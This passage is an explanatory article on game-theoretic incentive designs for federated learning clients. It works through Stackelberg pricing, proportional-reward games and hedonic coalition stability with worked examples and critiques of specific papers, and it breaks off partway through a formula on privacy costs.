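# Stackelberg, Coalition and Hedonic Games as Incentives for Federated Learning Clients

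## Federated learning and the games used to model participation

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or firms. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a server, which combines the updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the name in work at Google on models for phones. The text people type on their phones is very good for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes their passwords and private messages.

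Federated learning needs clients who agree to take part, and taking part uses their own resources. Researchers have therefore used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out what would make clients join and do a decent share of the work. The sections below explain the concepts that the proposed designs share, then cover nine of the designs, from a server that posts a price to groups that data owners form and dissolve by choice.

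### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters; write $w_t$ for the list. The server picks some clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch, works out which way to shift each parameter so that the model's errors on the batch shrink, makes a small shift that way and goes on to the next batch, perhaps passing over all its data several times. The client ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and uploads it. The server averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

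$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold. If two clients train in a round, one with 600 examples and the other with 200, the first gets three quarters of the weight. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. McMahan's group named this procedure federated averaging.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks gives a useful result by training two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks started from different random parameters, but it had a clearly lower error than either network when they started from the same ones. In federated averaging, every client begins the round from the same parameters, $w_t$. In the 2016 tests, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the standard approach of synchronising after every step.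 Those networks were tiny by present standards (the larger digit network had about 1.7 million parameters), but the basic steps of a round are still the same. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, describe the same loop of local training, upload, averaging and download for networks of organisations.

### Phones and institutions

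*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz et al., 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them. A round typically uses 50 to 5,000 clients, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Phones take part only when they are plugged in, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi. At least 5% of those in a round drop out, and any given phone will probably contribute only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 institutions. They are nearly always online, and the server can address each one individually.

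A server can hardly negotiate incentives with a million phones, but it can offer them all the same price. Paying each phone according to its record is harder because the server usually has no client identifiers in cross-device training. A dozen hospitals, by contrast, can talk to each other, sign contracts and leave the federation together.

In both settings the data differ from client to client. Client $i$'s examples come from a distribution $P_i$, and the data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when $P_i \neq P_j$ for some pair of clients. Avent and colleagues list several ways for this to happen. Clients may hold different mixes of labels, as with photographs of kangaroos, which come mostly from Australia. Examples with the same label may look different, as parked cars do with and without snow. The same input may call for different labels, as in next-word prediction,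 where the most likely word depends on who is typing. Some clients also have far more data than others. Differences in the correct label for the same input complicate cooperation the most, because no single model can then be right for everyone, and a client may do better with a few similar partners than with all of them.

### What a client gives up and what it gets

Computing and communication are the easiest burdens of participation to measure. Local training uses processor time and battery, and the client has to upload a whole model in every round it joins. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less and treated the computing burden as negligible by comparison. Privacy loss is harder to quantify. The raw data never leave the client, but the updates can still leak information about them. For instance, if a text model takes word counts as its input, a single update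 can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Firms also worry about helping a rival, who may contribute little and still receive the same final model.

Few people have asked practitioners how much each of these matters in practice. Kuo and colleagues did, in interviews with 21 people between May and September 2025. Hardly any of them worried about computing, since many of the applications were small; one interviewee spoke of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution. They worried about intellectual property, trust, legal approval, the engineering work of connecting different systems, and unequal benefit. Only four of the 21 worked for client organisations, and the others came from platforms and research groups, so much of this is second-hand evidence of what clients want.

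Clients' rewards are money and a better model. These sometimes overlap, since *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) counts business reputation and a share in the trained model as forms of payment. According to the interviews, the clients with the least or poorest data tend to gain the most from a shared model. That is one reason why existing networks tend to consist of organisations of similar size, which contribute roughly equally and all receive the result. Legal contracts hold these networks together. Clients and platforms were not using the incentive mechanisms from the research literature, and in the only case where anyone estimated contributions, academics did so on a system separate from the clients' network. The nine designs are therefore proposals that, at least between institutions, had not been adopted as of autumn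 2025.

The argument for incentives assumes that clients act in their own interest. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, contrast these rational clients with obedient ones, who follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and they regard obedience as unrealistic. A rational client may free-ride by sending back the model it has just received, perhaps with a little added noise, and still receive the final model.

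Game theory needs these gains and losses as one number. For client $i$, a general form is

$$u_i = p_i + v_i - c_i$$

where $u_i$ is the client's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, $p_i$ is the payment it receives, $v_i$ is the intrinsic value of the trained model to the client apart from any payment, and $c_i$ is the total cost of taking part. Each of the nine designs keeps only some of these terms. The survey by Zeng and colleagues, for example, defines a client's profit as payment minus cost, with no separate term for the model. That may suit a phone whose owner will get the improved keyboard whether or not the phone helped to train it, so that the improvement has no bearing on the decision to join. For a hospital that receives the model only by joining, $v_i$ may be the whole point.

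### Choosing at the same time: Nash equilibrium

Suppose two hospitals can each contribute to a shared model that both will receive. Each contribution improves the model by an amount worth 3 to each hospital and costs the contributor 4. If both contribute, each nets 6 − 4 = 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it nets 3 − 4 = −1 and the other gets 3. Each hospital therefore does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the model never gets built, although both would be better off if both contributed.

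Staying out on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing its own. In symbols, let $s_i$ be player $i$'s choice and $s_{-i}$ everyone else's. The choices $s^*$ are a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$. Paying each contributor anything above 1 would flip the example, since contributing would then be the better choice regardless of what the other hospital did.

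A game may have several Nash equilibria or none. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* that players then find it hard to predict the outcome. This is why papers in the field often prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

### Moving first: the Stackelberg game

When a server pays clients, it usually announces its terms first and the clients then respond. A game in which a leader commits first and followers respond is a Stackelberg game. Backward induction solves such a game by first finding the followers' best response to every move the leader could make, then finding the leader's best move given those responses.

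Suppose a server posts a price $r$ per unit of training work, and a single client chooses how many units $q$ to do. Each unit is worth 12 to the server. The work costs the client $q^2$, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The client's utility is $rq - q^2$ and the server's profit is $12q - rq$.

For a given price $r$, the client's payoff $rq - q^2$ is largest where its slope, $r - 2q$, is zero, so the client does $q = r/2$ units. The server can work this out too, so it can predict that a price of $r$ will bring in $r/2$ units and a profit of $(12 - r)\,r/2$, which is largest at $r = 6$. The client then does 3 units, the server earns 18 and the client earns 9. The leader's best commitment and the follower's best reply together form the Stackelberg equilibrium.

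This result depends on the server committing to its price, because once the client has done its 3 units, the server would be better off paying nothing. If the two chose simultaneously and nothing bound the server to its price, the only Nash equilibrium would be a price of zero and no work.

If the trained model is also useful to the client, with an intrinsic value of 2 for each unit of work, the client's best reply becomes $q = (r + 2)/2$. The server's best price falls to 5, but the client does more work than before, 3.5 units. The server has to know the client's intrinsic value to find that price. If it assumed the client cared only about money, it would offer 6 and earn 24 instead of 24.5. The loss is small, but this example has only one client and one unknown. The incentive problem changes considerably with what the server knows about its clients, and Zeng and colleagues sort incentive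 schemes by whether they assume complete, weakly complete or incomplete information.

### Choosing partners: coalitions and hedonic games

Sometimes clients decide whom to train with. A coalition is a set of clients that train together, a partition divides all clients into non-overlapping coalitions, and the grand coalition contains all clients. The number of possible partitions grows from five with three clients to 115,975 with ten.

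In a hedonic game, each player's utility depends only on who is in its own coalition. Drèze and Greenberg (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied people who care about both what they consume and which group they belong to, and introduced two concepts of individual stability. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), who focused on the core, and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, introduced the pure version, in which only the group matters. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, also allow the players to be robots or software agents.

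Hedonic games fit federated learning fairly well, because a client gets a model from its coalition, and that model depends on whose data trained it. The fit is worse when clients compete, since a firm then also cares how good a model its rivals build in other coalitions.

In the following example, A and B are hospitals with plenty of similar data, and C is a small clinic with a few unusual records. The numbers are utilities, and a dash means the client is not in the coalition.

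| Coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | – |
| A and C | 1 | – | 3 |
| B and C | – | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Adding C's records makes the joint model slightly less suited to A and B, so both hospitals prefer the pair to the trio, although C wants to join them.

A partition is Nash-stable if no client, moving alone and without needing anyone's permission, gains by joining another coalition or working alone. The grand coalition is Nash-stable because a member can only leave to work alone, which is worth 0. The partition with A and B together and C alone is not Nash-stable, because C would gain 5 by joining them and they cannot block the move.

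A partition is individually stable if no client can gain by moving to a coalition whose members would all accept it. By this definition, the partition with C apart is stable. A and B would each drop from 4 to 3 by letting C in, so they would refuse, and neither can gain by moving. The grand coalition is Nash-stable, so it is individually stable too.

A partition is core-stable if no group of clients would all be better off forming a coalition of their own. The grand coalition is not core-stable, because A and B would leave together and get 4 each. The partition with C apart is core-stable, because A and B already have the best they can get and C, already alone, can't form a different coalition without them. The other three partitions fail every test, because A and B would gain by joining each other.

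The appropriate definition of stability depends on how clients can join and leave a coalition. Nash stability suits an open network that anyone can join. Individual stability is a closer fit for hospitals that admit partners by contract, and if those hospitals can also plan to leave together, the core is the relevant test.

Stable partitions need not exist. Suppose a large client loses by pairing with a small one, while the small one gains. If they are apart, the small client will join the large one, and if they are together, the large one will leave, so no partition is Nash-stable. The core can also be empty with only three clients. Suppose A prefers B to C as a partner, B prefers C to A, C prefers A to B, and all three prefer any pair to the trio or to working alone. Whichever pair forms, one of its members and the client left out would both prefer to pair with each other.

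Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that a Nash-stable partition always exists when each client's utility is the sum of what it gains from each of its partners, and any two clients gain equally from each other. Whenever a client moves to a coalition it prefers, the total of these gains over all pairs that share a coalition rises by exactly the client's own gain. There are only finitely many partitions, so the moves must eventually stop, and the partition where they stop is Nash-stable. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, extended the result to a broader class, the subset-neutral games. The symmetry condition is often unrealistic in federated learning, because a client with little data often gains more from a partnership than a client with a lot.

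### Judging the outcome

A stable arrangement can still give poor results or cost more than anyone can pay. Individual rationality means that no client is worse off taking part than staying out. Zeng and colleagues write it as a profit of at least zero, which is equivalent only if staying out is worth nothing. A hospital that can train a decent model on its own records has a better alternative, so a scheme must offer it more than zero profit. Budget feasibility, which surveys usually call budget balance, means that payments do not exceed the money or surplus available for them.

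Social welfare is the total value to all parties minus all real costs, since payments between the parties cancel out. In the posted-price example without intrinsic value, welfare is $12q - q^2$ whatever the price, so the 3 units bought at equilibrium give 27, while the optimal 6 units would give 36. The server buys fewer than 6 because buying more would mean raising the price for every unit, including those it could have had for less. The welfare formula in the survey by Zeng and colleagues adds the payments to the server's profit, which leaves out the clients' costs. Adding the clients' profits instead gives the right total.

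The price of anarchy is the ratio of the optimum to the worst stable outcome, and the price of stability is the ratio of the optimum to the best stable outcome. Some authors invert these ratios. The two are equal when there is only one equilibrium, as in the posted-price example, where both are 36/27, or 4/3. In the table of three clients, they depend on the kind of stability. The grand coalition has a total utility of 11, the highest of the five partitions, and the partition with C alone has 8. Both ratios are 1 under Nash stability and 11/8 under core stability. Under individual stability, which both partitions satisfy, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 11/8.

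Payments between members can change which partitions are stable. A coalition has transferable surplus when its members can divide the value it creates as money. If C pays A and B 1.2 each for admission to the grand coalition, the utilities become 4.2, 4.2 and 2.6. A and B no longer gain by leaving together, and no other group can do better on its own, so the grand coalition is core-stable. C still gets more than the 0 it would get alone, and the total is still 11 because the payments only redistribute the value the three created.

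## A price for computing power: Sarikaya and Ercetin's Stackelberg game

In synchronous training, the server cannot start the next round until every chosen client has reported, so one slow client, called a straggler, delays all the others. In *CLIP*'s (2025) experiments with 20 clients, slowing four processors by a third made a round up to 24.2% longer, and putting four clients on 4G while the rest had 5G made it 12.7% longer.

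Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019), in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, proposed paying clients to compute faster. Their early, simple Stackelberg design resembles the posted-price example in the previous section, except that the server buys processor power, has a limited budget and is worse off the longer it waits.

### The client's reply

Client $i$ needs $c_i$ processor cycles to process one batch of its data. It runs at $P_i$ cycles per second, up to a limit $P_{\max}$, and the server pays it $q_i$ per unit of $P_i$. Its utility is

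$$U_i = q_i P_i - \kappa c_i P_i^2$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the chip. The second term is the energy the task uses. Nothing in the formula stands for the value of the trained model, so the client cares only about money and energy.

The utility is largest where its slope, $q_i - 2\kappa c_i P_i$, is zero, which gives

$$P_i^* = \frac{q_i}{2\kappa c_i}$$

as long as this is below $P_{\max}$. Doubling the price doubles the power, up to the limit, after which more money buys nothing. Other clients' choices do not enter the formula, so the followers have no strategic problem among themselves, and each has exactly one best reply.

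With that reply, the client receives $q_i^2/(2\kappa c_i)$ and spends $q_i^2/(4\kappa c_i)$ on energy, so it keeps half of its payment as profit whatever the price. Individual rationality therefore holds, at least for a client that would earn nothing by staying out.

The server loses that half because it pays the same price for every unit, although only the last unit costs the client that much to supply. It could instead offer each client a fixed sum, equal to the energy cost, for a fixed amount of power. The same money would then buy $\sqrt{2}$ times the power, about 41% more, and the average computing time would fall by 29%. Sarikaya and Ercetin's server already needs $\kappa$ and every $c_i$ to predict the clients' replies, so it has the information to do this.

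### The server's price

Let $T_i$ be the time client $i$ takes over one iteration, in which each of $K$ clients processes one batch. The server chooses prices to minimise

$$V\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i T_i\right] + \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i P_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i P_i \le B$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\max_i T_i]$ is the expected wait for the slowest client, $V$ is the weight the server puts on waiting time, and $B$ is its budget. Budget feasibility is thus built in as a constraint.

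The computing times are random and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. Sarikaya and Ercetin call $P_i/c_i$ the mean, which would make a faster processor take longer. Their formulas use $P_i/c_i$ as the rate, written $\lambda_i$ here, so the mean is $c_i/P_i$, which is the only reading that makes sense. With two clients the expected wait is $1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2 - 1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, and the number of terms grows quickly with more clients. When clients have different $c_i$, there is no closed formula for the best prices. Sarikaya and Ercetin prove only that the server spends its whole budget if $V$ is large enough.

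If all clients have the same $c$, the server pays each of them $B/K$. Setting $q^2/(2\kappa c) = B/K$ gives the equilibrium price, and the client's reply follows:

$$q^* = \sqrt{\frac{2B\kappa c}{K}}, \qquad P^* = \sqrt{\frac{B}{2\kappa c K}}$$

Equal prices are best, but the proof shows only that they satisfy the first-order conditions, which does not rule out a better set of unequal prices. The missing step uses the chance that everyone has finished by time $t$, which is the product of the terms $1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$. The budget fixes the sum of the $\lambda_i^2$, and the logarithm of each term is a concave function of $\lambda_i^2$, so the product is largest for every $t$ when the rates are equal.

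### How many clients to hire

Dutta, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race*, give the expected wait for the slowest of $K$ equal clients as $H_K/\lambda$, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. While all $K$ are still working, the first finishes after $1/(K\lambda)$ on average, the next after a further $1/((K-1)\lambda)$, and so on until the last one, which takes another $1/\lambda$ alone. Putting in the equilibrium power gives

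$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i T_i\right] = \frac{c\,H_K}{P^*} = H_K\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa c^3}{B}}$$

Adding clients lengthens each iteration because the server must wait for the slowest of a larger group and because each client gets a smaller share of the budget and so runs more slowly. Going from 4 clients to 16 on the same budget raises $H_K$ from 2.08 to 3.38 and $\sqrt{K}$ from 2 to 4, so an iteration takes about 3.25 times as long. The server would need about 10.5 times the budget to restore the original iteration time.

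More clients also mean more data per iteration, so the average update is less noisy and training needs fewer iterations. For smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions, Dutta and colleagues use a bound on the error after $J$ iterations that has the form

$$\frac{A}{K} + (1-\rho)^J\left(E_0 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $E_0$ is the starting error, measured from the best achievable, $\rho$ is the fraction of the remaining gap closed per iteration, and $A$ reflects the noise in small batches. The error cannot be guaranteed to fall below $A/K$, and adding clients lowers this floor, but with diminishing returns.

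Total time is the number of iterations multiplied by the length of each. *Tail-Latency-Aware Federated Learning with Pinching Antenna* (2026) justifies this multiplication for random round times. With $E_0 = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and a target error of 0.1, the bound never gets below the target with five clients or fewer. Total time is shortest with seven clients, because adding more slows the iterations too much. If the target is 0.05, the best number is 13.

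Sarikaya and Ercetin found the same pattern in a simulation on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their model was a single layer with 7,850 parameters, small even for 2019. They drew each client's $c_i$ at random between 500 and 1,500 cycles and computing times from an exponential distribution, then measured how long the model took to reach a target error. They averaged 50 runs for each setting. Total time first fell and then rose as the number of clients grew, so each budget and target had an optimal number of clients. A stricter target raised that number, as in the example above.

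They also found that a larger budget raised the optimal number of clients, which their formulas do not predict. When the server spends the whole budget, $B$ affects the iteration time only through the factor $1/\sqrt{B}$. That factor is the same for every $K$, even with unequal clients, so it cannot change which $K$ is best. The limit $P_{\max}$ may explain the finding, because once a few clients are running at full speed, the server can use extra money only to hire more clients. The finding could also arise if $V$ was too small for the server to spend the whole budget.

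### Testing the assumptions

The quadratic energy cost rests on a common approximation that a chip's power draw rises with the cube of its clock speed. A faster chip finishes sooner, so the energy for a fixed task rises only with the square. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) tested the approximation on two Android phones and found that, at top speed, it overstated the processor's power by 262% to 959%, depending on the type of core.

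Their measurements also suggest that the client's smooth reply, $q/(2\kappa c)$, is a poor description of the phones they tested. Between the lowest and highest clock speeds, the small cores of a Pixel 8 Pro became about 5.2 times faster but used only about 1.4 times as much energy per cycle, while the square law predicts about 28 times as much. On all five types of core, the energy for a fixed task rose by a smaller factor than the speed did. A client whose pay is proportional to speed would then always prefer the highest speed to the lowest, if it took part at all. The researchers measured only these two speeds, so one in between might be better still.

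The assumption of exponentially distributed times also matters, because if equal clients always took equal times, the factor $H_K$ would disappear and going from 4 clients to 16 would only double the length of an iteration. Researchers still use the assumption because it makes the mathematics tractable. For example, Goren, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadline and Batch Layered Synchronized Federated Learning*, assume exponential times for each layer of the network.

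Goren and colleagues are working on the other way to deal with stragglers, which is to stop waiting for them. A server can set a deadline and drop late updates, or use whichever layers a slow client has finished. By Dutta and colleagues' formula, waiting for only the first 12 of 16 equal clients shortens the expected wait by 62%, with no change in price. Asynchronous systems merge updates as they arrive. In one such method, FedBuff, the server updates the model after receiving a set number of client updates, as *Private Computation Space* (2026) explains. These remedies make it less worthwhile to pay for speed, but dropping the same slow clients every time biases the model against their data, and updates computed from an old version of the model can destabilise training.

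The server also pays for processor power but sees only the time at which each update arrives, so a client could claim more power than it used. Sarikaya and Ercetin's next design, in *Regulating workers in federated learning by Yardstick competition* (2020), ties the reward to delay instead. The server sets a desired average delay, and each client's pay depends on how far its own delay deviates from that target. Ercetin and Habibi (2023), in *Yardstick competition regulation for incentive mechanisms in federated learning*, extended this approach to unequal clients, setting their workloads and prices jointly.

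### Clients that set the price

In the 2019 game a client with a fast chip and a handful of examples earns as much as one with the same chip and thousands. Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*, had earlier put the price on data and reversed the order of moves. Each client names a price $q_i$ per unit of its training data, and the server then decides how many units, $s_i$, to buy from it. The server values that purchase at $a_i - b_i e^{-h_i s_i}$, where $b_i$ is the most the data can add, $h_i$ sets how quickly the benefit levels off, and $a_i$ is a constant. It buys until one more unit is worth exactly the price:

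$$s_i^* = \frac{1}{h_i}\ln\frac{h_i b_i}{q_i}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that this reply exists and is unique. The clients' side is harder because each client also chooses its transmission power and may pay another client to relay its update. A relay must still be computing when the update reaches it, so a client that sells more data is more useful as a relay but less able to use one. Feng and colleagues solve this part numerically and do not prove that an equilibrium exists.

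If we ignore the relays, a client with negligible costs does best by charging $h_i b_i/e$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The server then gains about $0.63\,b_i$ from the data, pays the client $0.37\,b_i$ and keeps $0.26\,b_i$. To set this price, the client has to know what its data are worth to the server, which is a demanding assumption for a phone.

Feng and colleagues ran the test as a calculation with nine clients at random positions and did not train a model. Six clients sent their updates directly to the server, client 3 went through client 7, and clients 5 and 6 went through client 4. Client 7 charged the highest price. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the update it relayed, but the server's value function assigns no value to relayed updates. Client 7 also had the highest $h_i b_i$ of the nine, which is enough to explain its price.

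### Influence in place of money

Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, use almost the same client problem without any payment. Their system, FLamma, has the server choose a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which scales down the steps that clients take in training. Each client then chooses $\tau_i$, its number of local epochs (passes over its own data), to maximise

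$$U_i = \gamma\,\omega_i \tau_i - c_i \tau_i^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the client's cost coefficient, and $\omega_i$ measures how close its model is to the shared one, with 1 meaning identical. The best reply is $\tau_i^* = \gamma\omega_i/(2c_i)$, which is Sarikaya and Ercetin's reply with $\gamma\omega_i$ in place of the price. But the client receives no money, so the first term amounts to assuming that clients enjoy influencing the shared model. A client that wants payment, or simply a good model, has no reason to follow this rule.

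The server's utility adds up $\gamma(\omega_i + \tau_i)$ over the clients and subtracts $t\gamma^2$, where $t$ is the number of the round. Substituting the replies gives

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i}{2t - \sum_i \omega_i/c_i}$$

The published formula omits the sums over clients. The expression applies only in later rounds, once it gives a value between 0 and 1. Until then, the server does best with $\gamma = 1$. After that, $\gamma$ shrinks as training continues, which is meant to stop the clients with the highest $\omega_i$ from dominating.

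In tests on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FLamma reached an average accuracy of 56.5% over three runs, compared with 40.4% for the best rival method and 22.5% for plain federated averaging. Accuracy also varied less between clients, with a variance of 242, compared with 458 and 1,615 for the other two. However, Javaherian and colleagues describe a set-up in which clients train for ten assigned local iterations, so the gains may owe little to clients choosing their own effort. They also report that the decay factor needs tuning for each task, which should be unnecessary if the server can calculate the factor's equilibrium value.

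## A fixed reward shared in proportion to contribution

In a second common Stackelberg design, the server announces a total reward, the clients decide how much data to train on, and each client's share of the reward equals its share of the data. Payments always add up to the announced total, so budget feasibility is automatic. With a price per unit, the total payment instead depends on how much work the clients choose to do. But under the fixed reward, whenever one client trains on more data, the others' shares shrink. The clients therefore play a game among themselves after the announcement, and the server has to predict the Nash equilibrium of that game.

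*A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed this design for computers that gather data from nearby sensors. Later designs have kept its central formula.

### The clients' game

Let $\tau$ be the total reward, $x_i$ the amount of data client $i$ trains on, $X$ the total over all clients, and $P_i$ the client's cost per unit of data, covering computing and communication. The client's utility is

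$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{X}\,\tau - P_i x_i$$

The client wants money and has no use for the model. It adds data until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when $\tau (X - x_i)/X^2 = P_i$, or

$$x_i = X - \frac{P_i X^2}{\tau}$$

Adding this up over the $M$ clients that take part gives $X = MX - X^2 \sum P/\tau$, where $\sum P$ is the sum of their unit costs. The total contribution is therefore

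$$X = \frac{(M-1)\,\tau}{\sum P}$$

Suppose the reward is 7 and three clients have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5. Together they contribute 2 × 7 / 3.5 = 4 units.

| Client | Unit cost | Data | Payment | Real cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.71 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| B | 1 | 1.71 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 4 | 7 | 4.29 | 2.71 |

The server pays 7/4 = 1.75 per unit, so any client with a unit cost above 1.75 stays out. In general, client $i$ stays in if $P_i < \sum P/(M-1)$. A and B earn 1.75 on units that cost them 1, but they do not supply more because extra data from either would lower the price of the units it already supplies.

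If a fourth client with a unit cost of 2 applied, the formula for all four would give it a contribution of −0.35, so it would have to leave and the others would recalculate without it. Its departure would lower the threshold from 1.83 to 1.75, which is still below its cost, so it would have no reason to come back.

The condition for staying in does not depend on the size of the reward. Doubling the reward to 14 would double the data each participating client contributes but would not attract the fourth client, at least while the first three still have data to spare.

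At equilibrium a client with share $s_i = x_i/X$ makes a profit of $\tau s_i^2$. This is never negative, so individual rationality holds for clients that would earn nothing elsewhere. With $M$ equal clients, their combined profit is $\tau/M$, so the server gets more from the same reward as competition grows. In a simulation by Zhan and colleagues, going from 2 clients to 10 raised the server's utility from about 3.2 to 7.2 and cut the average client's by 94.8%.

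Their proof that the clients' game has exactly one equilibrium is incomplete because they solve the equations for a given set of participants without showing that only one set is possible. The missing argument is short. For any total contribution $X$, client $i$'s share must be $1 - P_i X/\tau$, or zero if that is negative. The sum of these shares falls as $X$ rises and must equal 1, so only one value of $X$ is possible. An equilibrium needs at least two clients, because a lone client would collect the whole reward for any positive amount of data and so would always prefer to contribute less.

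### The server's reward

The server's utility is $\lambda g(X) - \tau$, where $g$ measures the quality of a model trained on $X$ units of data and $\lambda$ converts that quality into money. Zhan and colleagues assume that $g$ is concave, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. When they trained a model on the MNIST digits with varying amounts of data, their fitted accuracy curve rose by about three percentage points each time the data doubled.

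Since $X$ is proportional to $\tau$, the server's utility is a strictly concave function of the reward and has a single peak. The Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore unique. If $g(X) = \alpha \ln(1 + \beta X)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, the best reward is

$$\tau^* = \lambda\alpha - \frac{\sum P}{\beta(M-1)}$$

as long as this is positive. In the example, 7 is the best reward if $\lambda\alpha = 8.75$ and $\beta = 1$. Social welfare is then 9.80. If A and B had unlimited data, the optimum would be for them to supply 7.75 units and C none, for a welfare of 11.23, so the price of anarchy is about 1.15. The server buys too little because it pays 1.75 for units that cost 1, and C does work that the others could do more cheaply.

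To find $\tau^*$, the server must know the sum of the clients' unit costs, which clients may have reason to misstate. Each client must also know the total contribution of the others. Zhan and colleagues tried to avoid these requirements with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn higher rewards. The server's network took the rewards and contributions of the last five periods as input, and they trained the clients' networks in a simulated version of the game.

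With two clients whose unit costs were 1.5 and 4, the reward settled near 4.5 and the first client's contribution near 0.6. When the first client's cost rose to 3.5, the reward fell to 2.5 and that client's contribution to 0.18. These numbers match the formulas if the server's benefit is $10\ln(1+X)$. Zhan and colleagues list the factor of 10 twice, but applying it twice would give a reward of 94.5. The networks can evidently find the equilibrium, but the experiments calculated the server's benefit from the formula instead of training a model. The clients' networks also received the other clients' past contributions, although Zhan and colleagues used learning because clients do not share their decisions.

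In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (Liu and Wang, 2025), the server shares a reward among clients according to the data each holds in a round. Clients do not know the total, so they use an estimate of it. Data go out of date in this setting, so the server also sets how much old data clients may keep.

### Clients that hire data collectors

A hospital may have too little data to contribute much. *A Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lets clients hire workers to collect more. The server and the clients play the same game as before, with the price of the purchased data added to $P_i$. Each client then offers its workers a menu of contracts, designed so that every worker picks the contract meant for its ability.

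*A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) keeps the upper game and derives the formula for $\tau^*$ above, but replaces the contracts with reinforcement learning. The workers share their client's budget in proportion to the data they collect, get tired as they work, and decide at each step whether to continue.

The two levels depend on each other, so the method alternates between them. The server calculates $\tau$ from the clients' current unit costs, and any client whose calculated contribution is zero or less leaves. Each remaining client searches for the budget that gets its workers to collect the required amount of data. Dividing that budget by the data collected gives a new unit cost, and the cycle repeats until no client changes its plan. In a test with four clients, one dropped out after the first cycle and the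 other three settled on their plans within ten cycles. Cao and colleagues prove that the upper game has an equilibrium but do not prove that the cycle always converges.

They also report much higher server utility than under two rival schemes, one that fixes the price of data at 10 and one that draws it at random between 0 and 10. The rivals' high prices may account for much of the difference, since clients in another of their tests start at a unit cost of only 0.2.

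Both hierarchical designs also give clients a fixed cost that does not depend on the amount of data. Differentiating the utility removes this cost, so it does not affect the formulas, but it does affect whether a client should join. Suppose the reward is 7 and three clients each have a unit cost of 1 and a fixed cost of 1. If all three join, each makes 0.78 before the fixed cost and so loses money. If only two join, each makes 1.75 before the fixed cost, and the third stays out because it could make at most 0.60 by entering. Any pair can therefore take part, which gives three equilibria, although Huang and colleagues state that the equilibrium is unique.

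### Adding the cost of lost privacy

A client can limit what its updates leak about its data by capping the size of each update and adding random noise. Differential privacy measures this protection with a privacy budget, $\varepsilon$. Changing one record may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, usually with a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model worse. The server therefore wants clients to choose a large $\varepsilon$ and has to compensate them for the privacy they give up.

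Liu and Wang (2026), in *FEDBUD*, put this loss directly into the client's utility. In each round client $i$ chooses both $x_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$, and its utility is

$$u_i = \frac{\log(x_i\varepsilon_i)}{\sum_j \log(x_j\varepsilon_j)}\,\tau - a_i x_i^2 - b_i\varepsilon_i^2$$

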